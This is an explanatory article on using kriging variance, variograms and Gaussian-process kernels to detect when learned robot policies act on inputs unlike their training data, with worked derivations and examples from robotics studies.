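# Kriging variance as a signal that a learned policy is extrapolating beyond its training data

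## What does it mean for a learned policy to extrapolate?

Kriging is a statistical method for estimating a quantity at unmeasured locations from measurements taken elsewhere. *Kriging and Gaussian processes* (Mohammadi, 2026) traces its origins in mining to the empirical work of the South African engineer Danie Krige, which Georges Matheron turned into a theory in the 1960s. A mining company drills holes, assays the rock from each one, and needs to know the ore grade of the ground in between. Kriging estimates the grade at any point in the deposit and gives the expected squared error of that estimate, called the kriging variance. The variance is low near a drill hole and rises away from the holes, so a map of it shows where the estimates are well supported by measurements and where they are close to guesswork.

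Robots that learn from examples pose a similar problem. The program that controls such a robot will turn any camera image into a motor command, even an image unlike anything in its training data. The command has the same form whether or not the examples support it. A variance calculated over the program's inputs, instead of over a piece of ground, could in principle identify the unsupported commands. Testing this requires defining "unsupported". The usual term is extrapolation, which researchers use in at least three ways.

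### Policies and their training data

A policy is a learned rule that maps an input to an action. For a robot arm, the input is typically a few camera images and the current joint angles, the action is a list of target motor positions, and the rule is a neural network that runs several times a second. Engineers train policies in two main ways, and *Seeing the Bigger Picture* (2025), a study of robots that move about and handle objects, uses both. In behaviour cloning, an expert demonstrates the task, and training adjusts the network until its actions match the expert's. In reinforcement learning, the robot attempts the task itself and receives rewards, for instance for reaching or grasping an object, and training adjusts the network to increase its expected total reward.

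Behaviour cloning is a form of regression, so it depends on its training data. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes covariate shift, a difference between the inputs in the training set and the inputs in use, as one of the primary obstacles to trustworthy deployment. Such differences are common in homes and warehouses. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) reports that even policies built on large pretrained vision and language models remain highly sensitive to an object's shape and pose, to lighting, and to the wording of an instruction.

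The effect can be large. In *See to Reach, Feel to Grasp*, Alexiev, Lin and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train grasping policies for a simulated robot arm. During training, objects appeared only inside a marked box on a table. One of the policies, adapted from an earlier system, controls the arm and a five-fingered hand together and takes a set of 3D points on the object's surface as input. It grasped 98% of 78 benchmark objects in the standard test. With objects outside the box, its success rate fell to 15%, half the 30% that a fixed script with no learning achieved there.

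### Three meanings of extrapolation

Suppose a mug stands on that table ten centimetres outside the box. The simplest test of whether the policy is extrapolating is geometric. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) defines a prediction as interpolation if the new input lies in the convex hull of the training inputs, and as extrapolation if it does not. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of the training inputs, with weights that are never negative and add up to one. On a table, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched round the outermost training positions. The mug lies outside the band, so by this definition the policy is extrapolating.

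This test is attractive because it needs no model of the task. But *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (2024) points out that a hull can enclose a lot of empty space. If training had placed mugs only around the rim of the box, a mug in the middle would count as interpolation, although no example was near it. The test also stops distinguishing between new inputs when they have many dimensions, because nearly all of them fall outside the hull.

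Another approach is to measure how dense the training inputs are around the new one. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) uses "interpolation" to mean prediction where the density of training data is high enough. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (Grasselli, Chong and colleagues, 2025) describes one of several ways to estimate that density, which is to divide k − 1 by the number of training examples times the volume that the k nearest training inputs occupy. By this measure, the empty middle of the box counts as unfamiliar, and so does any part of it where examples are sparse.

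A policy can fail within the range of its training data if the data there are sparse. In *ComManip*, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated two-armed robot 50 demonstrations of placing a cup on a coaster. When the cup started in a patch five centimetres square on one side of the table or the other, the policy succeeded in 91.6% of tests within those patches. When the same number of demonstrations and the tests covered patches fifteen times as large, success fell to 17.4%. A hull drawn around the training positions on the table would have flagged few of the test positions, because they came from the same ranges. Sparseness probably doesn't explain the whole fall, since Lai and colleagues chose the small patches for clear views and easy reach.

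Density has no natural threshold, however, because the number of examples needed per square centimetre depends on how quickly the right action changes from one spot to the next. On an open table, demonstrations twenty centimetres apart may be enough to learn how to pick up a mug anywhere between them. Beside a shelf, where the arm has to come in at a particular angle, moving the mug two centimetres may change the right action.

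The third meaning depends on how far from a training example that example remains informative. A policy extrapolates in this sense when it acts on an input where the training data add little to prior assumptions about the right action. Conn, Johnson and Boveng (2015), in *On Extrapolating Past the Range of Observed Data When Making Statistical Predictions*, proposed a version of this for ecologists who estimate animal numbers in places they have not surveyed. Their rule labels a prediction at a new place an extrapolation if its variance exceeds the largest prediction variance at any surveyed place. The resulting boundary can differ considerably from the hull. With a quadratic curve, for example, a wide gap between observations can count as extrapolation even though there are data on both sides. In one simulated survey with samples clustered around a central base, the estimate of total abundance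 was 57% too high over the whole area and 16% too high within the boundary.

A robot's action is a list of numbers, whereas an animal count is a single number. *Identifying and characterizing extrapolation in multivariate response data* (Bartley, Hanks and colleagues, 2019) extends the variance rule to models with several outputs, so in principle the rule can also be applied to robot actions.

The cut-off gives a yes or no answer, but the variance is a matter of degree. Suppose the correct wrist angle for grasping a mug varies with the mug's position, and the angles at two positions ten centimetres apart have a correlation of 0.9. With the best linear prediction, a noiseless demonstration at one position removes 81% (the square of the correlation) of the variance of the angle at the other, leaving 19%. If the correlation is 0.2, the demonstration removes 4% and leaves 96%. The positions are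 the same in both cases, so the assumed correlation determines whether the policy is close to interpolating or has almost no information about the angle.

Every method has this dependence. Regions without data hold no information, as Engelke and colleagues put it, so any statistical guarantee about them needs added assumptions. An analyst can estimate the correlation from the training data, but applying that estimate outside the box assumes that actions vary there much as they do inside. A definition that doesn't use correlations has the same problem. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) considers every model of a chosen class that fits the training data perfectly, and takes their worst performance on any input within a given distance of those data. This "extrapolation uncertainty" grows with the distance, and its size depends on the class of models.

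### Training inputs as drill holes

Kriging states its assumption about correlation openly, in the language of random fields. A random field is a quantity that varies over a space and that one models as random, with nearby values correlated. Ore grade is the standard example. The ore is not literally random, of course; the probabilities stand for ignorance about it. The covariance function, or kernel, gives for any two points x and x′ how strongly the field's values there vary together:

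C(x, x′) = E[(Y(x) − μ(x)) (Y(x′) − μ(x′))]

Here Y is the field, μ its mean and E the expected value. A Gaussian process is a random field whose values at any finite set of points follow a joint normal distribution, so its mean and covariance function determine it completely. Once some values are known, the variance that remains at any other point is the kriging variance under the same assumptions. Mohammadi lists several differences between the two traditions, including how each derives its predictions and how each represents the dependence between nearby values. The most important difference for policies is that kriging has traditionally worked with two or three map coordinates, while machine learning also applies Gaussian processes to inputs with more dimensions. Balestriero and colleagues note that in the 1940s Kolmogorov and Wiener defined extrapolation as predicting the future of a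 Gaussian process from its past.

In the analogy with a policy, each training input is a drill hole, the demonstrated action is the assay, and the right action at a new input is the ore grade at an undrilled spot. The box on the table is the drilled part of the deposit, and the mug stands outside it. A policy trained by reward, like the one in the grasping experiment, has holes without assays, because nobody recorded a right action at each input. This matters little for the variance once the covariance function is fixed, because the variance then depends on where the inputs lie and, as Grasselli and colleagues observe, hardly at all on the values found there. But the missing assays make the covariance function harder to choose.

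Two cores from almost the same spot can differ, and so can two demonstrations, as when one person lifts a mug by the handle and another by the rim. More demonstrations from that spot would measure this variation more accurately but not reduce it. Statisticians call it aleatoric uncertainty, or noise. Only epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing data and shrinks as data arrive, concerns extrapolation. An alarm that mixed the two would go off even well inside the training data, wherever demonstrators had differed. The spread of a policy's outputs is therefore a doubtful sign of extrapolation, since, as Agia notes, policies that can represent several valid actions may produce very different ones from one moment to the next.

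The analogy has two weak points. The first is that a policy's inputs have no obvious measure of distance, whereas drill holes have coordinates in metres. A colour image of 320 by 240 pixels is a list of 230,400 numbers, and a small camera movement can change most of them while barely changing the right action. The usual remedy is to measure distance between embeddings, the vectors a network uses to represent its inputs internally. But these distances depend on the network, and Grasselli and colleagues warn that the size of such measures varies with the representation.

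Object position is only one of the ways a test can differ from the training data. *GraspLDP* (2026) reports tests of Diffusion Policy, a widely used design that generates actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. It grasped successfully in 62.8% of trials under training conditions, 48.9% with objects in new positions, 16.3% with changed visual conditions, and 11.4% with new objects. These numbers do not rank the kinds of novelty, because a shift of a few centimetres and a change of lighting cannot be measured on a common scale. They do suggest that an unfamiliar object in the centre of the range of training positions can be "farther" from the training data than a familiar object outside that range.

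The map also differs from policy to policy. Alexiev and colleagues built a second system in which a separate controller brings the hand to the object and the learned policy moves only the fingers, using only a short history of joint readings and commands. It grasped 96% of the objects in the standard test and 90% outside the box. This policy doesn't receive the object's place on the table as an input, so a mug beyond the edge is hardly a new situation for it. Lai and colleagues get a similar result by moving the robot's base until the target appears in the part of the camera image where it appeared in training. A policy trained only in the small patches then succeeds in 71.6% of tests across the wider workspace, averaged over three tasks.

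The other weak point is that a policy's actions help decide which inputs come next. Drilling in a poor spot does not move the ore, but a slightly misaligned grasp can produce images that no demonstration contains, which *Physical AI* (2026) calls policy-induced distribution shift. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes how this shift builds up when an early error takes the robot to a state the demonstrator rarely visited, where another error is more likely. Kriging variance averaged over a held-out set of demonstrations will therefore tend to be lower than the variance on the inputs the policy meets in use. One countermeasure, DAgger, lets the learner act and asks the expert for the right action in whatever states the learner reaches. Alexiev and colleagues trained their finger policy this way, using as the expert a second policy that had access to simulated contacts.

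### Novel inputs, wrong actions and failed tasks

An alarm on a robot could signal that the input is novel, that the action is wrong, or that the task will fail. These are separate events, and kriging variance is direct evidence only of novelty.

*HALOMI* (2026), a study of a humanoid robot that picks up bread and puts it on a plate, shows that a policy can often succeed on unfamiliar inputs. When the experimenters moved the bread and plate together to an unfamiliar location, the robot succeeded in six out of ten trials. When they changed the position of the bread relative to the plate, it succeeded in none, but in many of those failures it grasped the bread properly and went wrong only at the placing stage, for which the demonstrations contained no suitable movement. Ten trials is a small number, but an alarm triggered by the first unfamiliar image would have been wrong in most of the trials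 where the bread and plate moved together. In many of the trials where their relative position changed, it would have sounded before the robot made a mistake.

A policy can take wrong actions and still complete its task. The finger policy of Alexiev and colleagues succeeds in 85% of individual attempts, but reaches 96% because it has thirty seconds to retry. A task can also fail when nothing about the situation is new. Diffusion Policy failed in 121 of its 325 trials under training conditions, and a perfect detector of new positions, objects and lighting would have flagged none of those failures. Agia separates erratic failures, in which the actions contradict one another over time, from failures in which the robot acts consistently but makes no progress. An arm stalled above a mug, for example, may keep receiving the same familiar image.

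Some researchers define extrapolation by its outcome instead. *Can machines learn density functionals?* (2025), a review of machine learning in quantum chemistry, judges whether a task was interpolation or extrapolation only after the model has been applied, and counts accurate predictions as interpolation. That may be a fair way to describe a model's reach in hindsight, but an alarm can't use it because the alarm has to sound before the arm moves. It would also make "errors rise under extrapolation" true by definition. If novelty is measured separately from error, an experiment can test that claim.

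## How far does a training example inform its neighbours?

The mug example used invented wrist-angle correlations of 0.9 and 0.2 at a separation of ten centimetres. A real alarm needs an estimate of how fast correlation falls with distance. Geostatisticians get this estimate from the variogram, a curve showing how much two values of a field tend to differ at each separation.

### The variogram and its parts

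For a separation h, the variogram is half the expected squared difference between the field's values at two points that far apart:

γ(h) = ½ E[(Y(x + h) − Y(x))²]

If a demonstrator grasps a mug at two positions five centimetres apart, with wrist angles of 10 and 16 degrees, the pair contributes half the squared difference, 6²/2 = 18 square degrees, to the variogram estimate for five centimetres. Many authors, including Mohammadi, call this quantity the semivariogram and use "variogram" for twice its value, but "variogram" is commonly used for both.

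One curve can describe the whole field only if the expected squared difference depends on the separation and not on where the pair lies. If the field's mean and variance are also constant, the variogram is the covariance function turned upside down. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, or C(0) + C(0) − 2C(h). Half of that is

γ(h) = C(0) − C(h)

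where C(0) is the variance of the field. Some fields have a variogram but no covariance function of this kind. A quantity that drifts without limit has no finite variance, for instance, yet its differences over ten centimetres may behave the same way everywhere. Its variogram then never levels off.

An ordinary variogram rises as separation increases, then flattens. The level where it flattens is called the sill and equals the field's total variance. The separation where it reaches the sill is called the range, and two values farther apart than this are practically uncorrelated. The curve often starts above zero because samples from almost the same spot still differ. Geostatisticians call this jump the nugget, and Mohammadi attributes it to measurement error and to real variation over distances shorter than the sample spacing.

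*Residual Modeling Closes the Regression and Generative Policy Gap in Robot Learning* (2026) notes that human demonstrations vary in speed, accuracy and strategy. An engineer could measure this noise by repeating demonstrations from one marked position. Any nugget beyond this noise would come from the right action changing between demonstrated positions, and more closely spaced demonstrations would resolve it. If the nugget makes up most of the sill, kriging cannot predict the field accurately, according to *Geospatial Analysis for Optimization at Environmental Sites*, guidance from ITRC, a US coalition of environmental regulators. If the variogram is all nugget, neighbouring points are uncorrelated.

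### From length scale to range

A field with covariance C(h) = exp(−h) has variance 1, so its variogram is 1 − exp(−h), which is 0.39 at a distance of 0.5, 0.63 at 1 and 0.95 at 3. The variogram approaches its sill of 1 without reaching it. By convention, the practical range is the distance at which the variogram reaches 95% of the sill, which here is 3.

Machine-learning software normally reports a length scale, ℓ, instead of a range, and the conversion depends on the kernel. For the squared-exponential kernel, the correlation exp(−h²/2ℓ²) falls to 0.05 at h = ℓ√(2 ln 20), or about 2.45 length scales. The two Matérn kernels below lie between the exponential and the squared exponential in smoothness.

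| Kernel | Correlation at distance h | Variogram at h = ℓ, with a sill of 1 | Practical range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | exp(−h/ℓ) | 0.63 | 3.00 ℓ |
| Matérn 3/2 | (1 + √3h/ℓ) exp(−√3h/ℓ) | 0.52 | 2.74 ℓ |
| Matérn 5/2 | (1 + √5h/ℓ + 5h²/3ℓ²) exp(−√5h/ℓ) | 0.48 | 2.65 ℓ |
| Squared exponential | exp(−h²/2ℓ²) | 0.39 | 2.45 ℓ |

Even a kernel with a standard name can have more than one formula, so a published length scale is hard to interpret without the formula. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) use a Gaussian process to map where robot policies succeed. They write the squared-exponential kernel without the factor of 2, as exp(−h²/ℓ²), which makes the practical range 1.73 length scales.

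### The range as a cut-off

One simple rule would be to treat a policy as extrapolating when its nearest training example is farther away than the range. Geostatisticians already use the range in a similar way. ITRC suggests using it to set the search radius for kriging, since observations beyond the range are uncorrelated with the target.

The range is a very lenient limit for trusting a policy, though. With an exponential kernel, a single noiseless example at the practical range has a correlation of 0.05 with the target and removes 0.25% of the variance. At half the range, the correlation is 0.22 and the example removes only 5%. To remove half the variance, it has to lie within about 12% of the range, or 34% with a squared-exponential kernel. If the range were 30 centimetres, those distances would be about 3.5 and 10 centimetres. Several examples together remove more variance than one does,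 but still only a little if they are all near the range.

Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) found a similar pattern in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, where they predicted the biomass of central African forest from satellite, climate and terrain data. The variogram of biomass had a range of about 120 kilometres. For each test location, they deleted all training data within a certain radius and retrained the model. With no deletion, the model explained about 50% of the variation in biomass. It explained about 15% when the nearest training data was 50 kilometres away, less than half the range, and almost nothing beyond 100 kilometres. Unfamiliar readings probably don't account for the drop, because they had discarded test locations whose climate or satellite readings fell outside the values in the remaining training data.

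A graded measure avoids some of this. Bartley and colleagues divide each prediction's variance by the cut-off value, so a prediction just over the cut-off gets a ratio slightly above 1 and one far from the data gets a much larger ratio. An engineer could likewise divide distance by the range.

But neither ratio accounts for how much error the task allows. In *DemoGen*, Xue, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot to press a button, using scripted demonstrations at chosen positions on a table, and tested it with the button at 441 positions across a 30 by 40 centimetre area. The policy worked roughly in the areas surrounding the demonstrated positions. When they made the button four times smaller, which left less room for error, those areas shrank. The right motion towards a button hardly depends on the button's size, so a variogram of the demonstrated motions would presumably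 have looked much the same in both tasks.

This suggests setting the threshold on the remaining error instead of on distance. If wrist angles across a table have a standard deviation of 20 degrees, an example that leaves 19% of the variance reduces it to about 9 degrees. That may be accurate enough for picking up a mug, but probably not for putting a key in a lock.

### Estimating a variogram for a policy

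No published study seems to have fitted a variogram to a modern robot policy's demonstrations, so the procedure has to come from geostatistics. The engineer first chooses how to measure the distance between inputs. Centimetres on the table will do if only the mug's position varies, but if its shape or the lighting varies too, the distance has to be measured between embeddings.

The engineer next chooses the quantity to compare, such as the wrist angle at the moment of grasping. To compare whole actions, the engineer has to put their components on a common scale before adding the squared differences, since metres and radians are not comparable. If the policy produces a probability distribution over actions, the engineer could apply the variogram from *Kriging measure-valued data with sparse observations* (2025) to one component of the action at a time. This variogram, defined for distributions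 over a single number, replaces the difference between two values with the difference between two quantile functions. A quantile function gives the value below which a given share of the distribution lies.

Every pair of demonstrations then gives one point on a graph, with half the squared difference plotted against the distance. The resulting cloud is usually too noisy to read, so the analyst sorts the pairs into distance bins and takes the average in each:

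γ̂(bin) = (1/N) Σ ½ (yⱼ − yₖ)²

where N is the number of pairs in the bin, and yⱼ and yₖ are the two values in a pair. Finally, the analyst fits one of the standard curves, often giving more weight to bins with more pairs. ITRC advises fitting several curves and comparing them by cross-validation, in which each curve has to predict measurements left out of the calculation. Users of Gaussian processes usually skip the bins and choose the parameters that make the observed values most probable. For a standard Gaussian process, the computing time for this grows with the cube of the number of observations.

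Fifty demonstrations make 1,225 pairs, or about 120 per bin with ten equally filled bins. The pairs are far from independent, because each demonstration appears in 49 of them. *Kriging measure-valued data with sparse observations* warns that variogram estimates from few observations are unstable.

The size of the training area also limits how much of the variogram is usable. ITRC's rule of thumb is to ignore separations greater than half the largest distance between samples. A square training box with 30-centimetre sides has a diagonal of about 42 centimetres, so its variogram is usable up to about 21 centimetres. If the variogram is still rising at that distance, the data cannot show the range, and an engineer would have to guess it to decide how far outside the box is too far.

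### Variograms of image embeddings

Researchers have estimated variograms from neural-network embeddings, but for other purposes. In *Enhancing Contrastive Learning for Geolocalization by Discovering Hard Negatives on Semivariograms*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how to find where a photograph was taken. They used a dataset of about five million street-level images with known locations, and computed embeddings with CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. For pairs of images, they compared the difference between the embeddings with the distance between the locations. The difference grew with distance up to a point and then levelled off, as in an ordinary variogram.

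The researchers used the fitted curve to adjust training. Their model learns by telling the correct location of a photograph from incorrect ones. Incorrect examples that look more alike than the curve predicts get extra weight if they are far apart on the map, because they are useful hard cases. They get less weight if they are close together, because calling them wrong is misleading. The share of photographs placed within 25 kilometres of the right spot rose from 19.8% to 21.5%. The researchers did not try to detect unfamiliar inputs.

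Chen and colleagues measure difference by averaging one minus the cosine similarity and then halving the result. *NARA* (2026) proves that, for vectors of length one, one minus the cosine similarity equals half the squared distance, which is the quantity the classical measure averages. Chen and colleagues' values are therefore half the classical ones, but the range is the same.

The larger difference is that distance is measured on the map and the embeddings are the values, whereas a policy would need distances between embeddings, with actions as the values. Later work on satellite embeddings also measures distance on the map and treats the embeddings as values. *OCELOT* (2026) compares about 11.5 million pairs of points on land and scales the result by the expected distance between two random unit vectors. *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests but buffered spatial validation narrows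 their advantage* (2026) comes closest to a test for extrapolation, because it uses variogram ranges to decide how far apart to keep training and test locations. It estimates a range for each dimension of two kinds of embedding. The medians are 9.4 and 10.5 kilometres, but the middle half of the ranges for the first kind runs from 5.9 to 15.6 kilometres, so a single range would describe the whole embedding poorly.

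An embedding variogram may not have a visible range. *MIND the Gap* (2026) studies embeddings of places on Earth, and its curve is still rising at 8,000 kilometres. The study therefore takes the typical value at the largest separations as a reference and reports the distance at which the curve reaches half of it. A robot engineer could use the same measure when the training box is too small to show a sill.

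Chen and colleagues' version could also serve as a preliminary check in robotics. Plotting embedding differences against the mug's displacement in centimetres would show whether the embedding changes as the mug moves. If the curve were flat, embedding distances could not be used to detect a mug outside the training box.

### Whose action, or whose error?

The range depends on which quantity is chosen, even in the same place. In the study by Ploton and colleagues, biomass had a range of about 120 kilometres, while the climate, terrain and satellite variables had ranges of roughly 250 to 500 kilometres. For a robot, the main quantities to choose from are the demonstrator's action, the policy's own action, and the policy's error or success.

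The variogram of the demonstrator's actions describes how quickly the right action changes as inputs get farther apart, and therefore how far from its own input a demonstration is informative. A policy trained only by reward has no demonstrations, so an expert would first have to label some of its inputs with the right action.

The policy's own action is much easier to get, because the network produces one for any input. But its variogram measures how smooth the policy is, and a smooth policy can be wrong everywhere. Suppose a fault adds five centimetres to every position command. The differences between commands stay the same, so the variogram doesn't change, yet the robot misses every mug. A policy that always gives the same command has a variogram of zero at every distance, from which one would wrongly conclude that one example is enough for the whole table.

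*A Unified Framework for Probabilistic Dynamic-, Trajectory- and Vision-based Virtual Fixtures* (2025) describes a system whose calculated action is zero outside the demonstrated regions, so the robot stands still there. A separate uncertainty estimate, which grows outside those regions, activates a second policy that brings the robot back. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (2025) reports tests in which a cup was placed between several training positions, and others in which it was moved gradually out of the camera's view. The policy kept producing movements that closely resembled those in its training data. These movements look regular, so a variogram of them would give little indication that the cup was somewhere new.

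Error and success are closer to what an operator cares about. If success is 1 and failure is 0, the variogram at a given distance is half the probability that two trials that far apart end differently. Its sill is p(1 − p), where p is the overall success rate, so a policy that succeeds in 90% of trials has a sill of 0.09. Liao and colleagues modelled a graded score instead. They ran 2,331 trials on a real robot across three tasks, varying the object's position, the table's height and the camera's viewpoint. With a budget of 100 trials, using the model to help choose each one typically saved 20 to 40 trials compared with random testing.

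Liao and colleagues fit their model to test trials rather than demonstrations, because demonstrations record actions and usually contain only successes. The variance is therefore high where nobody has tested the policy, which could be in the middle of the training data.

Errors can also mislead because a flexible model can fit its training data almost perfectly. Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, warn that such overfitting can hide any pattern in the errors. Ploton and colleagues, for example, found no spatial correlation in the variogram of their model's errors, even when they tested on randomly chosen data left out of training. When they left out whole regions instead, the share of variation the model explained fell from 53% to 14%.

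The demonstrator's action is therefore the best of these quantities to model for an extrapolation alarm. Errors and failures, measured at a known distance from the training data, are better used to test whether the alarm works.

### Where a single range misleads

The right action may change faster in one direction than in another. If a mug is moved sideways, the robot might have to turn its wrist a lot, but if the mug is moved away, the robot only has to reach farther. ITRC recommends separate variograms for different directions on a map, and Liao and colleagues fit a separate length scale for each factor they vary. Both approaches need data that vary in every direction of interest. *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025) describes an experiment in which all the demonstrations of putting a pen in a holder took place on a table 80 centimetres high. Because no two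 demonstrations differ in table height, their variogram cannot show how far they apply to higher or lower tables. The policy adapted poorly to other heights. Adding random errors of up to five centimetres to the robot's height reading during training helped, so how far a demonstration applies depends partly on how the policy uses its inputs. Estimating a range for each direction is much harder with hundreds of dimensions than with two or three.

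Ranges also differ by region. Xue and colleagues distinguish between moving the arm through free space and handling an object, and note that the critical actions are concentrated in the latter. A single variogram averages over both, so the fitted range will tend to be too long near a shelf or during contact, and an alarm based on it will sound too late. Fitting separate variograms would help, although each would be estimated from fewer pairs.

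At some boundaries the right action jumps. For example, if a post stands in the middle of a table 40 centimetres wide, the arm should pass it on the left when the mug is in the left half and on the right when the mug is in the right half. If these actions are coded as −1 and +1 and mugs are spread evenly along the table, about 11% of the pairs four centimetres apart lie on opposite sides of the boundary and call for opposite actions. The variogram at four centimetres is then about 0.22, against a variance of 1. This average suggests a moderate correlation everywhere, although a demonstration predicts the right action perfectly on its own side of the post and always predicts the wrong one on the other side.

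Images from the same demonstration are not independent samples, and treating them as independent can make a model look better than it is. Roberts and colleagues show this with location data from 43 elk in Canada. Their model of where elk choose to go seemed outstanding when each animal's records appeared in both the training and the test data. Its performance was worse, and much less consistent, on animals left out of the training data.

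Robot data have the same structure. Fifty demonstrations of 200 images each give 10,000 images and almost 50 million pairs. Only about 2% of those pairs come from within a single demonstration, but many of them are consecutive images with nearly identical inputs and actions, so they can fill the shortest distance bins. The variogram then starts too low, because it reflects how smoothly one person moves and leaves out how much people differ. Using only pairs from different demonstrations fixes this, but leaves few pairs at short distances, where the variogram's shape has the most influence on kriging.

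## How is kriging variance calculated, and what does it add to distance?

A variogram describes pairs of points, but an alarm has to compare one new input with all the training inputs at once. Kriging does this by combining the correlations between all the pairs into a single variance.

### From gold grades to best linear prediction

Danie Krige worked in the gold mines of the Witwatersrand in South Africa, where the owners had to decide which sections of rock, called panels, were worth extracting. In the early 1950s, according to *Explaining and Connecting Kriging with Gaussian Process Regression* (Marinescu, 2024), mines estimated a panel's gold concentration by averaging the samples taken inside it or at its border. Krige noticed that panels with rich samples tended to contain less gold than the samples suggested, and panels with poor samples tended to contain more. He corrected the estimate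 by taking a weighted average of the panel's samples and the samples from the whole mine. If the mine averages 10 grams of gold per tonne and a panel's samples average 20, a weight of 0.6 on the panel and 0.4 on the mine gives an estimate of 16.

Georges Matheron kept the weighted average but gave each sample its own weight based on its location. He chose the weights that minimize the expected squared error and named the method after Krige. Deutsch, Szymanski and Deutsch (2014), in *Checks and measures of performance for kriging estimates*, list parallel work in forestry, meteorology and mathematics. Cressie (1990), in *The origins of kriging*, judges such forerunners by how close they came to optimal linear spatial prediction with an estimated mean.

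### Simple kriging

The simplest version starts from a known mean μ and a known covariance function C. Let x₁ to xₙ be the training inputs, Y₁ to Yₙ the values there (demonstrated wrist angles, for example), and x₀ the new input. The prediction is the mean plus a weighted sum of the training values' departures from it:

Ŷ(x₀) = μ + Σ λᵢ (Yᵢ − μ)

The expected error is zero whatever the weights λᵢ, so the expected squared error is just the variance of Ŷ(x₀) − Y(x₀). Written out in covariances, it is

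V(λ) = C(0) − 2 Σᵢ λᵢ C(xᵢ, x₀) + Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ λⱼ C(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The first term is the error from ignoring the training data and guessing the mean. The second is the reduction in error from putting weight on examples that correlate with the target. The third is a penalty for putting weight on examples that correlate with one another, because their departures from the mean tend to coincide instead of averaging out.

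The expression is shorter in matrix form. Let k be the column of covariances between the training inputs and the new input, and K the n-by-n table of covariances among the training inputs. With a prime to mark a column turned into a row,

V(λ) = C(0) − 2λ′k + λ′Kλ

Setting the derivative with respect to the weights to zero gives 2Kλ − 2k = 0, or λ = K⁻¹k. This is a minimum as long as no training value is an exact linear combination of the others. Putting these weights back into V gives the simple kriging variance:

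σ²(x₀) = C(0) − k′K⁻¹k

With one training example and a field of variance 1, the formula reduces to 1 minus the squared correlation, so a correlation of 0.9 left 19% of the variance in the mug example. The formula does not use the training values, so an engineer who has already chosen C can map the variance before anyone records a demonstration.

If the demonstrations are noisy, K becomes K + τ²I, where τ² is the noise variance. The column k stays the same because the target is the right action without the noise. The variance at a training input is zero if the demonstrations have no noise. With a field variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.25, a single demonstration leaves a variance of 0.2 at its own location.

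### The same variance from a Gaussian process

Marinescu also derives the Gaussian-process prediction and compares it with kriging term by term. If the field is Gaussian, the value at x₀, given the training values, is normally distributed, with the simple kriging prediction as its mean and the simple kriging variance as its variance. Kriging uses only the field's means and covariances. The Gaussian process also assumes normality, which makes it possible to calculate probabilities, such as a 95% chance that the right wrist angle lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the prediction.

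The equality helps to explain what the variance means for a policy, which makes its own predictions and does not use kriging at all. Suppose the policy chooses action a where kriging would predict Ŷ. Under the Gaussian model, the expected squared error of a, given the training data, is

(a − Ŷ)² + σ²(x₀)

If the covariance function is right, the kriging variance is therefore a lower bound on the expected squared error at that input for any policy that learns only from these data, whatever its architecture. A policy can still be inaccurate where the variance is low, because the first term can be large. The bound doesn't apply to a policy pretrained on other data, which may contain information about mugs that the fifty demonstrations lack.

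Kriging models the right action as a random field, although the right action is presumably a fixed function of where the mug stands. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) gives an interpretation of the kriging variance without randomness. The kernel defines a norm, a number that is larger for functions that are bigger or rougher. The square root of the kriging variance at x₀ is the largest error that noiseless interpolation can make there for any function with a norm of at most one. For a function with a norm of 20, the bound is 20 times as large.

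This bound gives a guarantee in principle, but nobody knows the norm of the function that gives the correct action. If that function jumps, as when the correct action switches from passing a post on the left to passing on the right, it has no finite norm under the usual kernels, so the bound does not cover it.

### When the mean is unknown

Simple kriging requires knowing the mean action in advance, even in places without demonstrations. Ordinary kriging assumes only that the mean, μ, is the same everywhere. Its prediction is a weighted sum, Σ λᵢYᵢ, whose expected error is μ(Σ λᵢ − 1). Making the weights add up to one removes this error for every μ.

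The weights now have to minimise V(λ) subject to that constraint. A Lagrange multiplier ψ, the standard device for such problems, changes the equation for the weights to Kλ = k + ψ1, where 1 is a column of ones. Solving for ψ and substituting gives

σ²ₒₖ(x₀) = σ²(x₀) + (1 − 1′K⁻¹k)² / (1′K⁻¹1)

The extra term is the variance added by not knowing the mean. The simple kriging weights add up to 1′K⁻¹k, and the remainder, 1 − 1′K⁻¹k, is the weight that simple kriging gives to the mean. The variance of the best linear estimate of the mean from the training data is 1/(1′K⁻¹1). The extra term is therefore small where nearby examples carry most of the weight, and large where the prediction relies on the mean. Marinescu shows that a Gaussian process gives the same variance if its prior for the unknown mean is flat.

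Assuming a wrong mean increases the error in the same places. If the assumed mean is off by δ, the expected squared error rises by δ² times the square of the mean's weight. Deutsch and colleagues saw a pattern consistent with this in three deposits. They predicted known samples from 5 to 100 others, leaving out samples from the same drill hole. With many samples, ordinary kriging did better than simple kriging for copper and for bitumen in oil sands, where the mean had weights of up to 0.1, even though simple kriging should in theory have the smaller error. In a zinc deposit, the mean's weight was negligible and the two methods did about equally well. They attribute the difference to a mean that varies across the deposit. A robot's average action probably varies across its workspace too, which favours ordinary kriging for the prediction.

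### Three training points on a line

Suppose a demonstrator has grasped a mug at positions 0, 1 and 2 along a line, where one unit is ten centimetres. The wrist angle has a variance of 1 in suitable units, the demonstrations are noiseless, and the covariance at distance h is C(h) = exp(−h).

Neighbouring positions have a covariance of e⁻¹ = 0.368 and the two ends a covariance of e⁻² = 0.135, so

K =
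| | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.368 | 0.135 |
| 1 | 0.368 | 1 | 0.368 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.368 | 1 |

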